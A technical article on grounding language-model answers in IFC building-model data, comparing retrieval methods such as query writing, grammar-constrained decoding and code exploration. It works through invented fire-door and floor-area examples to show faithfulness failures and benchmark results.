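# Grounding language-model answers in structured project data

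## What project records are and what grounding an answer in them means

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of existing text. That text may well cover fire doors in general, but it will not include the fire rating of a particular door on the second floor of a particular office, because that value is in the project's own database. The usual remedy is grounding, in which software fetches the relevant data, places them in the model's context (the text it works from when it answers) and instructs it to base its answer on them. This helps, but the model can still state a value that the data do not contain, misstate one that they do, or give advice that they do not justify.

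### Records, properties and blanks

Construction projects increasingly keep their data in a building model, a database that describes a building's elements, their properties and their relations. A record is the stored data about one thing, such as a door. It holds properties, which are named values such as FireRating = 60. The schema defines in advance which kinds of record, property and relation the database may hold, for example that a door can have a fire rating and belong to a storey.

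The common schema for building models is Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), an open standard from the organisation buildingSMART that lets one vendor's program read a building model made in another's. In IFC, a door is an object with its own identifier, its properties sit in a separate property set, and a third object, *IfcRelDefinesByProperties*, links the two. This link is many-to-many, so forty identical doors can share one property set, and one door can have several. A modeller can also attach a property set to the door's type, the shared description of all doors of one design, and every door of that type then shares those properties. Software that checks only the property sets attached directly to a door will miss a rating stored on its type.

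buildingSMART's *IfcPropertySet* specifies that programs interpret a property by its name and that the prefix "Pset_" marks the property sets that belong to the standard. Anyone may add sets without the prefix, as software vendors do. The standard set for doors, buildingSMART's *Pset_DoorCommon*, includes FireRating, along with separate properties for whether the door is a fire exit, closes by itself or stops smoke. FireRating is a text label that follows the national fire safety classification. It has no unit, so "60" means sixty minutes only by local convention.

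Even when a standard name exists, people may not use it. IFC has had a standard attribute for the width of a door since its earliest versions, but Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, found it under Width, Rough Width, NominalWidth and Breite (German for "width") in the 37 building models they collected from 21 projects.

A blank is a property with no stored value, and IFC allows two kinds. The property may be missing from its set, which buildingSMART defines as meaning that its value "has not been set at this time". Or the property may be listed by name without a value, because buildingSMART's *IfcPropertySingleValue* requires a name but not a value. A blank FireRating does not by itself show whether the door has no fire rating or has one that nobody entered.

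### Four corridor doors

In this invented example, a user asks which of four corridor doors to replace so that the corridor meets a 60-minute fire requirement. The building model holds these values, and fire ratings on this project are recorded as a number of minutes.

| Door | FireRating | Any other stored fire rating |
|---|---|---|
| D-101 | 60 | none |
| D-102 | 30 | none |
| D-103 | blank | none, in any property set or on the door's type |
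| D-104 | blank | Brandschutz = 60, in a vendor's property set |

According to the building model, D-101 meets the requirement and D-102 does not. The model can't be used to determine whether D-103 does. D-104 is harder to judge because Brandschutz, which means "fire protection", may or may not be the vendor's name for the fire rating. The German text of buildingSMART's *Pset_DoorCommon* translates FireRating as Feuerwiderstandsklasse, "fire resistance class", so looking up Brandschutz in the standard does not link it to FireRating.

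### From question to recommendation

At first the context holds the user's question but no door records. The whole building model is seldom small enough to paste in, so something has to select which records to include. *A Hybrid Framework for Natural Language Querying of IFC Models* (Lamsal, Zlatanova and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 1.7 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, for the raw file of one small two-storey house.

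In IfcLLM, built by Lamsal and colleagues, a program first copies the building model into ordinary database tables, one of which has a row for each stored property of each element. The language model receives a summary of the tables and writes a query to fetch particular rows, and the database returns those that match. The language model then checks whether the rows are enough or it needs to query again, for up to five rounds. Finally, it writes an answer from the question and the accumulated results.

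Suppose that the query for the four doors asks only for rows named FireRating. If the blanks are properties missing from their sets, they have no rows, so the database returns two doors and the other two vanish. A better query starts from the list of four doors and fetches everything that might bear on fire. Its results then have to become text, a step known as serialization. In JSON, a common notation for structured data in which "null" marks an absent value, the doors come out like this:

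```
[{"door": "D-101", "FireRating": "60"},
 {"door": "D-102", "FireRating": "30"},
 {"door": "D-103", "FireRating": null},
 {"door": "D-104", "FireRating": null, "Brandschutz": "60"}]
```

A system's designers choose how much of the record to write out for the language model. MCP4IFC, a set of tools through which a language model can query and edit IFC files, starts with a short JSON summary of basics such as each element's identifier, type, name and location. Nithyanantham, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2025) preferred this to the raw file because raw IFC is long and inefficient for a language model to process. Such a summary may omit fire ratings, in which case the model would have to request them separately.

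The language model uses the serialized records to write its answer, a set of statements about the doors, such as that D-102 has a stored rating of 30. A recommendation adds an action, in this case replacing D-102. It depends on the records, the 60-minute rule the user supplied, and the user's aim of meeting that rule by replacing doors rather than, for instance, upgrading them.

The language model therefore both writes the query and words the answer, while the database runs whatever query it receives. Questions that require combining several values leave more room for error than a single look-up. Nithyanantham and colleagues put 65 questions about a duplex house to two language models. Of the 27 questions whose answers were directly in the building model, GPT-5 mini got 25 right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 21. Of the 16 that required counting, combining or calculating, each got 7 right. These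 scores are somewhat generous because the researchers marked partly correct answers as correct.

### Faithful answers and true answers

A statement is faithful if the supplied records support it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this for both prose and tables by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. "According to the records, D-102 has a fire rating of 30" passes, but the same sentence about D-103 fails. The statement need not match the source's wording, and some inference is allowed. One of their examples adds the running times of three films to get the length of a trilogy, which takes more inference than seeing that 30 is less than 60.

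Passing this test does not make a statement true. Rashkin and colleagues do not judge factuality and leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. *IFC models for (semi)automating common planning checks for building permits* (2020) describes a tower whose building model classified the balcony slabs as walls. A language model that counted the walls faithfully from those records would include the balcony slabs. Errors can also arise when the data is loaded into the database. IfcLLM works out which rooms connect by drawing a box around each one, and in a duplex two of the boxes overlapped, so the database recorded an opening between rooms A201 and A202 that does not exist. Likewise, if someone entered a 60-minute rating for door D-101 but the installed door is rated for 30, a faithful answer will repeat the error. Better grounding cannot fix that, so someone has to check the data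 or the door itself.

A statement can also be correct without being supported by its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which trained annotators compared machine-written summaries with the original news articles. One summary dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. However, when summaries added unsupported material, rather than distorting something in the article, more than 90 per cent of it was wrong. Those systems were far weaker than current language models, so the rate does not carry over, but a reader who sees "30" beside D-103 still cannot tell a good guess from a stored value.

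An evaluation that scores only the final answer will miss this. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over company data, notes that a response can contain both the expected answer and unsupported claims. For example, when asked for the fire rating of a house's front door, IfcLLM correctly replied that the database held none. It added that a search for property names containing "Fire" had found nothing, and that the door's only properties were IsExternal and ThermalTransmittance. Yet its reply to another question about the same house lists the same door with FireExit = True. Lamsal and colleagues counted all 30 answers for this house as correct. They print the reply without the rows behind it, so the error could be in the query or in the reading of its results. Faithfulness is measured against the records supplied, so if the query returned only those two properties, the reply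 was faithful but still wrong about the database.

Researchers differ on how much outside knowledge a grounded answer may use. The grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) instructs the language model to answer exclusively from the given context, which, taken literally, would forbid translating Brandschutz. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels sentences that depend on outside knowledge separately from fabricated ones. "D-104 has a 60-minute fire rating" would get the outside-knowledge label if the vendor does use Brandschutz in that sense. Hellin and colleagues vary the rule with the question. A simple look-up must rest on the building model alone, but when the data cannot fully answer a question, the answer may make assumptions if it states them. This seems the right rule for D-104, because the answer can then include the useful 60 figure while disclosing that reading it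 as a fire rating is an assumption.

Under either rule, a language model with access to the data can still give unfaithful answers. Hellin and colleagues let language models write and run code against the entire building model, look at the result and try again. Another language model judged between 65.5 and 68.1 per cent of the answers given by GLM 4.7, the stronger of the two language models tested, to be faithful. This result comes from one language model on deliberately varied building models, some of them untidy, so it is not a general rate.

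### Inventing, misreading and overstating

A faithful answer to the question about the four doors could run as follows:

> D-102 needs to be replaced because its stored fire rating is 30 minutes and you need 60. D-101 can stay because its stored rating is 60. The records contain no fire rating for D-103, so you'll need to find it before deciding. D-104 has no FireRating either, but a vendor's property named Brandschutz ("fire protection") holds 60. You'll need to confirm that this is the door's fire rating.

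Each answer below departs from it in one respect.

| Failure | Faulty passage | What the records support |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | "D-102 and D-103 both have a fire rating of 30. Replace both." | No rating for D-103 |
| Misreading | "D-101 has a fire rating of 30 and D-102 has 60. Replace D-101." | The same two values, the other way round |
| Overstating | "Only D-101 has a FireRating of 60. Replace D-102, D-103 and D-104." | Replacing D-102, and finding out about the other two |

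Inventing means stating a record, property or value that the supplied records do not contain. Misreading means misreporting something in those records, for example by attaching a value to the wrong door or mistaking what a property measures. Overstating means drawing a stronger conclusion than the records, the rules and the user's aims justify, and its most harmful form is an unsupported recommendation.

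*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that other classifications overlap but do not fully match. Inventing corresponds closely to what Maynez and colleagues call extrinsic hallucination, which adds material from outside the source, and misreading to intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents material in it. Overstating needs a separate name here because their terms describe errors in news summaries, which do not usually recommend actions.

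Overstating is also the hardest of these failures to catch, because the answer contains no wrong value. A program can search the records for D-103's supposed 30 and fail to find it, and it can compare D-101's supposed 30 with the stored 60. The overstated answer is correct that only D-101 has a FireRating of 60. Its mistake is to treat a blank as a failed requirement, which could lead the user to replace two sound doors. An answer can also overstate by treating a blank as a pass. "Replace D-102; the other three comply" would leave a door of unknown rating in the corridor.

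IfcLLM gave a similar answer when asked for the total height of the two-storey house. In the records, the ground floor is at 0.0 metres and the attic floor is at 2.7, and IfcLLM gave the total building height as 2.7. The elevations and the subtraction are correct, but the attic and the roof stand above that upper floor. One could call this a misreading, since the reply treats the distance between two floors as the height of the building. The reply was still recorded as correct in the results, although Lamsal and colleagues imagine the question coming from an official checking the house against a legal height limit.

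## Finding the records that answer a question

The model could answer the question about the four corridor doors faithfully only because the context held everything relevant, including the vendor's Brandschutz value for D-104. Without that value, a language model could read every record correctly and still report that it found no fire rating for the door. Researchers have tried five main ways of finding the records that answer a question, and many systems combine them.

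| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting the file | The question and the file's text | An answer | The file does not fit, so part of it is missing |
| Searching by text similarity | The question and a list of property definitions | The likeliest property names | The project stores the value under a name that is not on the list |
| Writing a query | The question and a description of the database | A query, then the records that match it | The query runs but finds the wrong records, or none |
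| Writing a query under a grammar | The same, plus the names a query may contain | A query with valid names only | Valid names in the wrong combination |
| Exploring with code | The question and access to the file | Code, its results, more code and finally an answer | The search stops too early |

### Pasting the file into the context

With this method nobody has to build a database or write a query. The language model receives the question and the text of the building model, and it answers from what it reads. The trouble is size. Smirnov, Bloch and colleagues (2026), in *IDS-Constrained Text-to-Graph Querying for IFC Models*, compared pasting with query writing on one sample project from the software company Autodesk. They wrote 16 requests, such as "List all doors", and had the language model return the identifiers of the matching elements. A program then scored the returned set against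 the correct one:

overlap = elements in both sets ÷ elements in at least one of the sets

Suppose the request is for doors with a stored FireRating, and the correct set is D-101 and D-102. A system that returns D-101, D-102 and D-103 scores 2/3, and one that returns only D-101 scores 1/2.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.09 when it worked from the file's text, and 0.08 when the researchers added the project's data requirements. The newer Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 0.05 without the requirements and 0.02 with them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash instead wrote queries to a database holding the same project, its average rose to 0.67.

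Truncation explains much of that gap. The project ran to more than a million tokens, both as a raw IFC file and as condensed JSON, so the language model received only part of it and couldn't list doors that were in the rest. It couldn't guess their IFC identifiers either, because each is an encoded string of 22 characters. Between 40 and 56 per cent of the responses also weren't valid JSON, so the scoring program had no list to read. The experiment therefore shows that pasting fails when the file doesn't fit, but not how well a language model would find the doors in a file that does.

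A bigger context window raises this limit but does not remove it. In *A Hybrid LLM–Knowledge Graph Architecture for Information Retrieval in Smart Buildings*, Laurenzi, Callisto De Donato and Porumboiu (2026) used data from a single two-storey house and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose window holds up to a million tokens. Their first set-up, which supplied formal vocabularies for buildings and sensors, still frequently overflowed the window. After they cut the input to under 60,000 tokens, the system could answer questions about the building but not about sensor readings, because the model kept querying for temperatures in a database that held only the sensors' identifiers. Supplying only the schema, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, solved the problem. The researchers suspect that the extra text had obscured what the user wanted, although they did not test this separately.

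Designers can also paste in a summary of the building model instead of the whole model. In *Enabling Cross-Study Comparison*, Hellin, Fuchs and colleagues (2026) gave GLM 4.7 a fixed summary of the elements and asked it 74 questions. It declined to answer 52 per cent of them and answered 28 per cent faithfully. When it could run code to look things up, it declined 15 per cent and answered 72 per cent faithfully. GLM 4.7 marked its own answers, but it did so under both conditions. The weakness of a summary is that someone has to decide what goes into it before the question is asked.

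### Matching the question to a property name

A more selective approach is to work out which properties the question concerns before fetching any values. Lamsal and Zlatanova, in *Query2Property*, built a search over the official IFC definitions for this purpose. For each standard property, their program joins the name of its set, its own name, its description and the kinds of element it applies to into one short text. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, converts this into 1,024 numbers. It does the same with the user's question. The program then ranks the properties by cosine similarity, where q is the list for the question and v the list for a property:

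S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The top few names go into the prompt of a second language model, which can then use the name FireRating in a database query instead of guessing a name like "fire_resistance".

On 55 test questions, the search ranked the right property first 48 times, second six times and third once. For "Is railing R3 outside the building?" it ranked the railing's diameter first and the correct property, IsExternal, third. For a question about the "fire rate" of a beam, it ranked the spread of flame on a slab above the beam's fire rating, with scores of 0.7908 and 0.7869. Because scores can be this close, it makes sense to pass several candidates on to the next step.

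The researchers found that adding a sample question to a property's definition could move that property to first place. However, they wrote the samples after seeing the misses, and the samples closely paraphrase the test questions. The list of correct answers is also lenient in places. For the voltage rating of an unspecified "sensor S1", it includes a property of railway axle-counting equipment.

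This search returns the standard's name for a property, which may differ from the name in the project's file. For D-104 it would very probably return FireRating from *Pset_DoorCommon*, which is the correct standard name, but a query built on it finds a blank. Brandschutz can't appear in the results, because the search covers only the official definitions. One remedy would be to index the property names in the project's own file alongside the standard ones, perhaps with a few sample values. The embedding model handles several languages and might well place Brandschutz close to "fire rating". This is a guess, since Lamsal and Zlatanova tested only English definitions and did not measure whether better property matching leads to better final answers.

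The property name is often only one of several mismatches. Hellin and colleagues give the example of finding the width of "door 1" in a building model made with a German version of the design program ArchiCAD. The door is named "Tuer 001", its width is in a set named ArchiCADProperties rather than *Pset_DoorCommon*, and the property is called Breite. A system that gets any of these wrong returns nothing.

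### Writing a query

A language model can also write a query for a database to run, as in IfcLLM. The database can search all the records, however large the project is.

Many systems that work with building models use a graph database, which stores things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. In *LLM-assisted Graph-RAG Information Extraction from IFC Data*, Iranmanesh, Saadany and Vakaj (2025) made every entity in an IFC file a node and every reference between entities an edge. The graph of one small building had 47,310 nodes and 82,652 edges. They gave GPT-4o the graph's schema, some formatting rules and a few worked examples, and it wrote queries in Cypher, a query language for graphs. They report an accuracy of 68 per cent.

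IFC stores properties separately from the elements they describe, so a query needs several steps even to get from a room to its floor level, and one wrong step usually gives an empty result. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. "Roof" may mean the structure or the space beneath it, so the researchers added rules to the prompt to distinguish the two. One of their printed worked examples pairs a question about the living room's floor area with a query for the height of walls, which may be a flaw in the examples they used or only a printing error.

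Smirnov and colleagues shortened the path by copying each property directly onto the node of its element. A request for all doors with a fire rating then becomes very simple:

```
MATCH (d:IfcDoor)
WHERE d.FireRating IS NOT NULL
RETURN d
```

Although it uses the standard's own name, this query misses the 60 stored for D-104. Searching for any property with "Fire" in its name, as IfcLLM did for the front door of the small house, would miss it too. To find it, a system has to look first at the names that the doors really carry. In IfcLLM's table of properties, that takes one short query:

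```
SELECT DISTINCT property_name
FROM property
WHERE element_type = 'IfcDoor';
```

The result would include both Brandschutz and FireRating, and a second query could then fetch their values. Lamsal and colleagues avoid the first query by listing up to 100 property names in IfcLLM's prompt. As they acknowledge, large building models often have hundreds, so the list may omit the relevant one.

Simplifying the data to make it easier to query also removes information that some questions need. The graph built by Smirnov and colleagues keeps only three relations: which storey contains an element, which parts make up a whole, and what an element consists of. It drops the relations that tie a door to its opening and a room to its boundaries, so no query of the graph can determine which two rooms a fire door separates, even if the original file contains that information. The conversion, as they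 describe it, also collects only the property sets attached to the element itself, so it would miss a fire rating stored on the door's type.

Laurenzi and colleagues found a similar gap. They put nine questions to two versions of their system, each with a different kind of graph database. Neither version could find the rooms next to a given room, because the data linked rooms only through the walls and slabs between them. One version gave a wrong answer, while the other wrote a correct query but failed to interpret the results and returned no answer. One version failed four of the nine questions and the other failed three, and neither could count the sensors in the house. The researchers then asked each question five times with the language model's randomness set to zero and got the same wording every time, so asking again does not protect against this kind of error.

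In the Autodesk project, too, written queries had weaknesses that the average of 0.67 does not show. About 17 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's queries were not valid Cypher and did not run. Its score also fell from 1.00 on easy requests to 0.22 on hard ones, which involved following relations from one element to another.

### Restricting the query with a grammar

Smirnov and colleagues tackled invalid queries by controlling how the language model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

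p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The researchers' program checks the query written so far against a grammar, a formal description of the allowed queries. It sets the score of any token that would break the grammar to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, that token has a probability of 0 and the language model cannot choose it.

Suppose the model has written "WHERE d." and must name a property next. It can write "Fire", because a permitted name, FireRating, begins that way. If "Resistance" is then a likely next token, the program masks it, because no permitted name begins with "FireResistance". Masking makes it impossible for the model to invent a name, which an instruction in the prompt would only make less likely.

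The permitted names come from the project's Information Delivery Specification (IDS) and from the building model itself. The IDS is a file in another buildingSMART format that defines, in machine-readable form, the properties a project must contain and the values they may take. The program also scans the model for further names, because real projects contain valid data that nobody specified. Where the two sources conflict, the specification takes precedence. In this test it allowed only 0, 30, 60 and 90 as fire ratings, so a query could not have searched for a value stored as, say, "EI 60".

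Masking requires direct access to the scores, so the researchers used two small language models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, that they could run themselves.

| Language model | Grammar | Queries that run | Names that exist | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | No | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | No | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
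| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The grammar eliminated invented names and queries that would not run. This nearly doubled the 7B model's overlap score but barely changed the 3B model's, so most of the smaller model's errors must have had another cause.

Those errors were concentrated in requests with several steps. With the grammar in place, both language models scored 1.00 on simple requests such as listing all doors. On the five requests that required following relations, the 7B model scored about 0.03 and the 3B model about 0.13. One of these was to list the spaces on Level 2 larger than 12 square metres. With the variables renamed for clarity, the correct query is:

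```
MATCH (storey:IfcBuildingStorey)-[:DECOMPOSES]->(room:IfcSpace)
WHERE storey.Name CONTAINS '02' AND room.GrossFloorArea > 12
RETURN room
```

To write the query, the language model has to choose DECOMPOSES over CONTAINS, work out that this project labels Level 2 "02", pick the right kind of floor area, and apply each condition to the right thing. Wrong choices also use valid names, so the grammar accepts them, and the query runs but returns the wrong rooms or none.

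Smirnov and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak multi-step reasoning, but their printed grammar may also be a cause. It allows conditions only on the first thing matched, and it always returns that thing. The correct query above has one condition on the storey and another on the room, and it returns the room, which comes second. If their software follows the grammar as printed, neither language model could have written this query, however well it reasoned. The grammar may therefore partly explain the scores of 0.03 and 0.13. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.22 on the hard requests without a grammar.

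The technique would not help with D-104 either. The program also takes names from the file, so Brandschutz would be a permitted name. But FireRating is permitted too and looks like the obvious choice, so the language model can write a valid query that misses the stored value.

### Exploring the building model with code

None of these approaches lets the language model look at the data, notice something unexpected and look again. Hellin and colleagues built their code-running system around this ability. The language model writes a short Python program, and the results or any error messages are added to its context. It then either writes another program or answers the question. If it reaches a fixed number of rounds without an answer, the system replies that the building model does not contain the information.

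For the corridor doors, the first program might print each door's FireRating and return 60, 30 and two blanks. The blanks, for D-103 and D-104, are a reason to run a second program that prints every property of those two doors and of their types. It would find Brandschutz = 60 for D-104 and nothing relevant for D-103, and the faithful answer needs both results.

In an earlier version of the system, described in *Natural Language Information Retrieval from BIM Models* (Hellin, Nousias and Borrmann, 2025), the language model could use only 29 ready-made functions. It reached 80 per cent accuracy. According to the later paper, 25 per cent of the errors came from functions that worked incorrectly and 20 per cent from missing functions. The later version removed this restriction by letting the language model write its own code.

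To test the newer system, Hellin and colleagues assembled ifc-bench v2, a public set of 1,027 tasks, each with a question, a reference answer and one of 37 building models. They used half of the tasks during development and reported results for the other 514. For comparison, they had the same language model, GLM 4.7, write a single program, receive its output once, and then answer or decline.

An answer counts as correct only if it is faithful, complete, transparent about its source or method, and relevant to the question. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, so declining to answer earns no credit.

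| | Exploration | Single program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 56.0% | 19.1% |
| Declined to answer (range over four variants) | 5.8–6.8% | 43.0–55.1% |
| Correct, out of questions attempted | 60.1% | 42.6% |
| Faithful, out of questions attempted | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Complete, out of questions attempted | 81.5% | 52.9% |

Much of exploration's advantage over a single program comes from attempting more questions. When a single program searches the wrong place, it finds nothing, and the language model usually has to decline. Exploration was also more accurate on the questions it attempted, even though the single-program version had probably declined the harder ones.

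The variants in the table added software documentation or ready-made functions to the basic set-up. None made a measurable difference to GLM 4.7's exploration, which scored between 55.4 and 56.6 per cent. A weaker language model, GLM 4.5 Air, scored 25.7 per cent when exploring without these additions, which is better than GLM 4.7 with a single program. Documentation raised this to 30.6 per cent. Handwritten functions lowered it to 15.4 per cent, because the language model kept calling them without making progress until it ran out of rounds.

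Two cases show how the extra rounds help. In one building model, the second level was named "OK OG2", and the system found it by going through the storeys after several standard look-ups failed. Another question required the volume of concrete in the walls, which the file did not store. Over 13 rounds, the system identified the concrete layers, computed the volume of each wall and took the share belonging to those layers. With only a single program, the language model declined to answer.

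The faithfulness figure of 68.1 per cent means that nearly a third of the attempted answers were marked unfaithful, either for a claim without support or for certain wrong values. Under the marking rules in Hellin and colleagues' *Enabling Cross-Study Comparison*, a measurement in a look-up or count question has to come within 2 per cent of the reference answer, and a count has to match it exactly. If a program overlooks two doors and the language model accurately reports the resulting count, the answer is faithful to what the program retrieved but fails this test. The figure therefore doesn't show how common retrieval failures and unsupported claims each were.

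To test whether a language model can do this marking reliably, Hellin and colleagues had two building experts and two language models mark the same 74 answers. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The language models agreed with each other at 0.70 to 1.00, depending on the criterion, while the experts, working separately, agreed at 0.32 to 0.57. After the experts discussed their differences, the language models agreed with the experts' joint verdict at 0.48 to 0.85. That is good enough for comparing systems, but all the markers had a reference answer, which a user with a real question would not have.

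### Why direct look-ups scored lower than geometry

In ifc-bench, exploration got 66.7 per cent of the geometric questions right, but only 55.6 per cent of the direct look-ups. This seems counterintuitive, because the building model already stores the answers to the look-ups.

Hellin and colleagues offer two main explanations. About a quarter of the look-ups concern materials, which IFC keeps in nested structures. A wall points to a set of layers, and each layer points to its material. The language model often stopped before the end of the chain, and it got only 42 per cent of these questions right. Many look-ups also require a full list, where one omission makes the whole answer wrong, whereas the answer to a geometric question is usually a single number.

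The marking rules probably also contribute. For geometric questions, they require a plausible value and a stated method rather than a close match with the reference, because different standards for measuring floor area, for example, give different results. The samples are also small, with 72 look-ups and 57 geometric questions, so chance alone could produce a difference of this size. With a single program, look-ups did better than geometric questions, as expected, at 23.9 per cent compared with 5.3 per cent.

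The finding suggests that even questions that sound easy can get incomplete answers. Answering "Which doors on this floor have a fire rating?" takes no calculation, but it requires finding every matching door, and a user can't tell from the answer alone whether one is missing.

### What the difference between test sets implies

IfcLLM's first-attempt accuracy looks far better than 56 per cent, ranging from 93.3 to 100 per cent across three building models. Lamsal and colleagues asked it 30 questions about each model. It answered all 30 correctly for the small house, 28 for the duplex and 29 for an office building with 99 rooms.

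The three failures show how a query can go wrong without containing an invented name. When asked which properties the duplex's walls have, IfcLLM fetched every property of every wall, and the result overflowed the context. When asked for the office building's exit doors, it fetched all the doors. To find the duplex's height, it added up the floor elevations instead of subtracting the lowest from the highest. A second attempt or a different language model corrected each failure, but the researchers knew which answers were wrong. A user would notice an overflow but could not tell from the answer alone that a height was wrong.

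IfcLLM scored nearly twice as high as exploration with code, but nobody has run both systems on the same questions, so the scores don't show that its method is nearly twice as good. The buildings alone don't explain the gap, because ifc-bench also includes the house and the duplex. It adds many others, however, some with thousands of faults such as missing attributes or wrongly classified elements. The questions differ more than the buildings. Lamsal and colleagues wrote 30 common questions to check that their system worked, and reused them for each building. The questions in ifc-bench include requests for long lists, estimates and information that the building model lacks. The marking also differs. IfcLLM got full marks for giving the distance between two floors as the height of the house, an error that comparison with a correct reference answer should have caught.

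The two groups do agree that repeated rounds of queries help. When Lamsal and colleagues tested IfcLLM without its separate graph database, it missed two of the 30 questions about the small house with one round of queries and none with repeated rounds. That is a gain of about 7 percentage points, compared with 37 in ifc-bench. The gain is probably smaller because IfcLLM works on tables that its developers have already put into a uniform layout, so the data holds fewer surprises.

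The Munich group's results show how much a score depends on the test. Its earlier system, which used the ready-made functions, scored 80 per cent on 99 questions. The later one, which had more freedom, scored 56 per cent on a larger, more varied set with stricter marking. Hellin and colleagues consider that too low for unsupervised use where safety is at stake. The language models in all these tests are weaker than the best now available, so current systems may well score higher.

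Even then, an average would be a poor guide to accuracy on a particular project. Within ifc-bench, accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the project. It was notably higher for building models from a university course, where checking and correction were part of the coursework, than for most others of similar size. The checking may explain the difference, but coursework may also be simpler than professional work. A team choosing a system would learn more from a few dozen questions about its own building model, provided that some concern values stored under unexpected names, as with D-104.

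## Queries that run but use the wrong definition or scope

A query can return a wrong number even when it runs without an error and every name in it exists. In this invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, rent rooms on a site with two buildings. Every room listed below is on a storey named Level 2.

| Room | Building | Use | Tenant | Gross area (m²) | Net area (m²) | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
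| 201 | Main | Office | Alder | 30 | 27 | 1 |
| 202 | Main | Office | Alder | 40 | 36 | 2 |
| 203 | Main | Corridor | Alder | 20 | 19 | 3 |
| 204 | Main | Office | Birch | 50 | 45 | 1 |
| 211 | Annex | Office | Alder | 55 | 52 | 1 |

Someone at Alder asks, "How much office space do we have on Level 2 of the main building?" On this project, office space means net floor area, which leaves out the floor that columns and similar elements cover. Alder's staff may see only Alder's rooms. The correct query is:

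```
SELECT SUM(room.net_area)
FROM room
JOIN storey ON room.storey_id = storey.id
WHERE storey.building = 'Main'
  AND storey.name = 'Level 2'
  AND room.use = 'Office'
  AND room.tenant = 'Alder';
```

It returns 27 + 36 = 63 m². Each query below departs from it in one respect.

| Error | What the query does | Result (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | Adds up gross areas | 70 |
| Wrong join | Matches rooms to storeys by the name "Level 2", which brings in room 211 | 115 |
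| Double counting | Also joins rooms to their doors, so room 202 appears twice | 99 |
| Omitted filter | Leaves out the condition on use, which adds the corridor | 82 |
| Rows the user may not see | Leaves out the condition on tenant, which adds Birch's office | 108 |

All six totals look equally plausible. The last one also discloses Birch's 45, because anyone who knows Alder's 63 can subtract it from the total.

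Test questions often name the kind of area, so they don't test whether the language model can choose the right definition. Iranmanesh and colleagues, for example, asked for the "NetFloorArea" of a living room and the gross floor area of an entrance hall. A user who asks only for "the area" leaves that choice to the model. *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) sets building-model tasks that include choosing between net and gross measurements and subtracting openings from wall areas. The best score over all 100 tasks was 50.2 per cent, but 45 of them involve editing the building model, so the score does not measure querying alone.

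The double-counting error is called a fan trap. *Grain Theory* (2026) explains it in terms of grain, meaning what one row represents. In the example, each row represents a room before the join and a room-door pair after it. A program can detect this change from the schema alone, and totalling the doors for each room before joining prevents the error. Counting door types as doors is also a grain error. If forty identical doors share one type, the query returns 1 instead of 40.

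### How enterprise benchmarks stand

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from business databases. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system that gives the language model an up-to-date schema, which eliminated an estimated 98.7 per cent of errors in table and column names. However, 174 queries still ran and returned the wrong result. By the paper's estimate, 60 to 70 per cent of these totalled at the wrong level, 15 to 20 per cent joined tables wrongly, and 15 to 20 per cent dropped or reversed a filter. A grammar that permits only valid names does not prevent these errors either.

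*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from three organisations' private data warehouses, which are databases kept for reporting. The current release has 9,128 questions and databases averaging about 100 tables each. One question is about the rooms in the "Stata building", which the rooms table identifies only as building 32. The best system got 11.4 per cent of the questions right using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 10.8 per cent using GPT-5.2. When the researchers supplied the right tables, columns, joins, codes and intermediate steps, accuracy rose to only 30.1 per cent.

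They then examined 275 queries that were wrong despite such hints. Grouping and ordering accounted for 22.8 per cent of the errors, joins for 10.9 per cent and omitted filters for 10.6 per cent. One question asked about privately owned academic buildings, but the query left out both conditions and covered every building. *NIFT-SQL* (2026), from November, still gives 10.8 per cent for the current release. Newer language models may well do better.

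Scores on Spider 2.0, another test built on business databases, are very different. On its 547-question Snow version, an early agent using GPT-4o scored 12.98 per cent. The top entry on the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* scored 90.31 per cent, and *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) lists an entry at 93.97 in a May 2026 snapshot. However, three systems that scored 63 to 73 per cent on Spider 2.0-Snow scored only 27 to 37 per cent on that paper's own test of nested company data.

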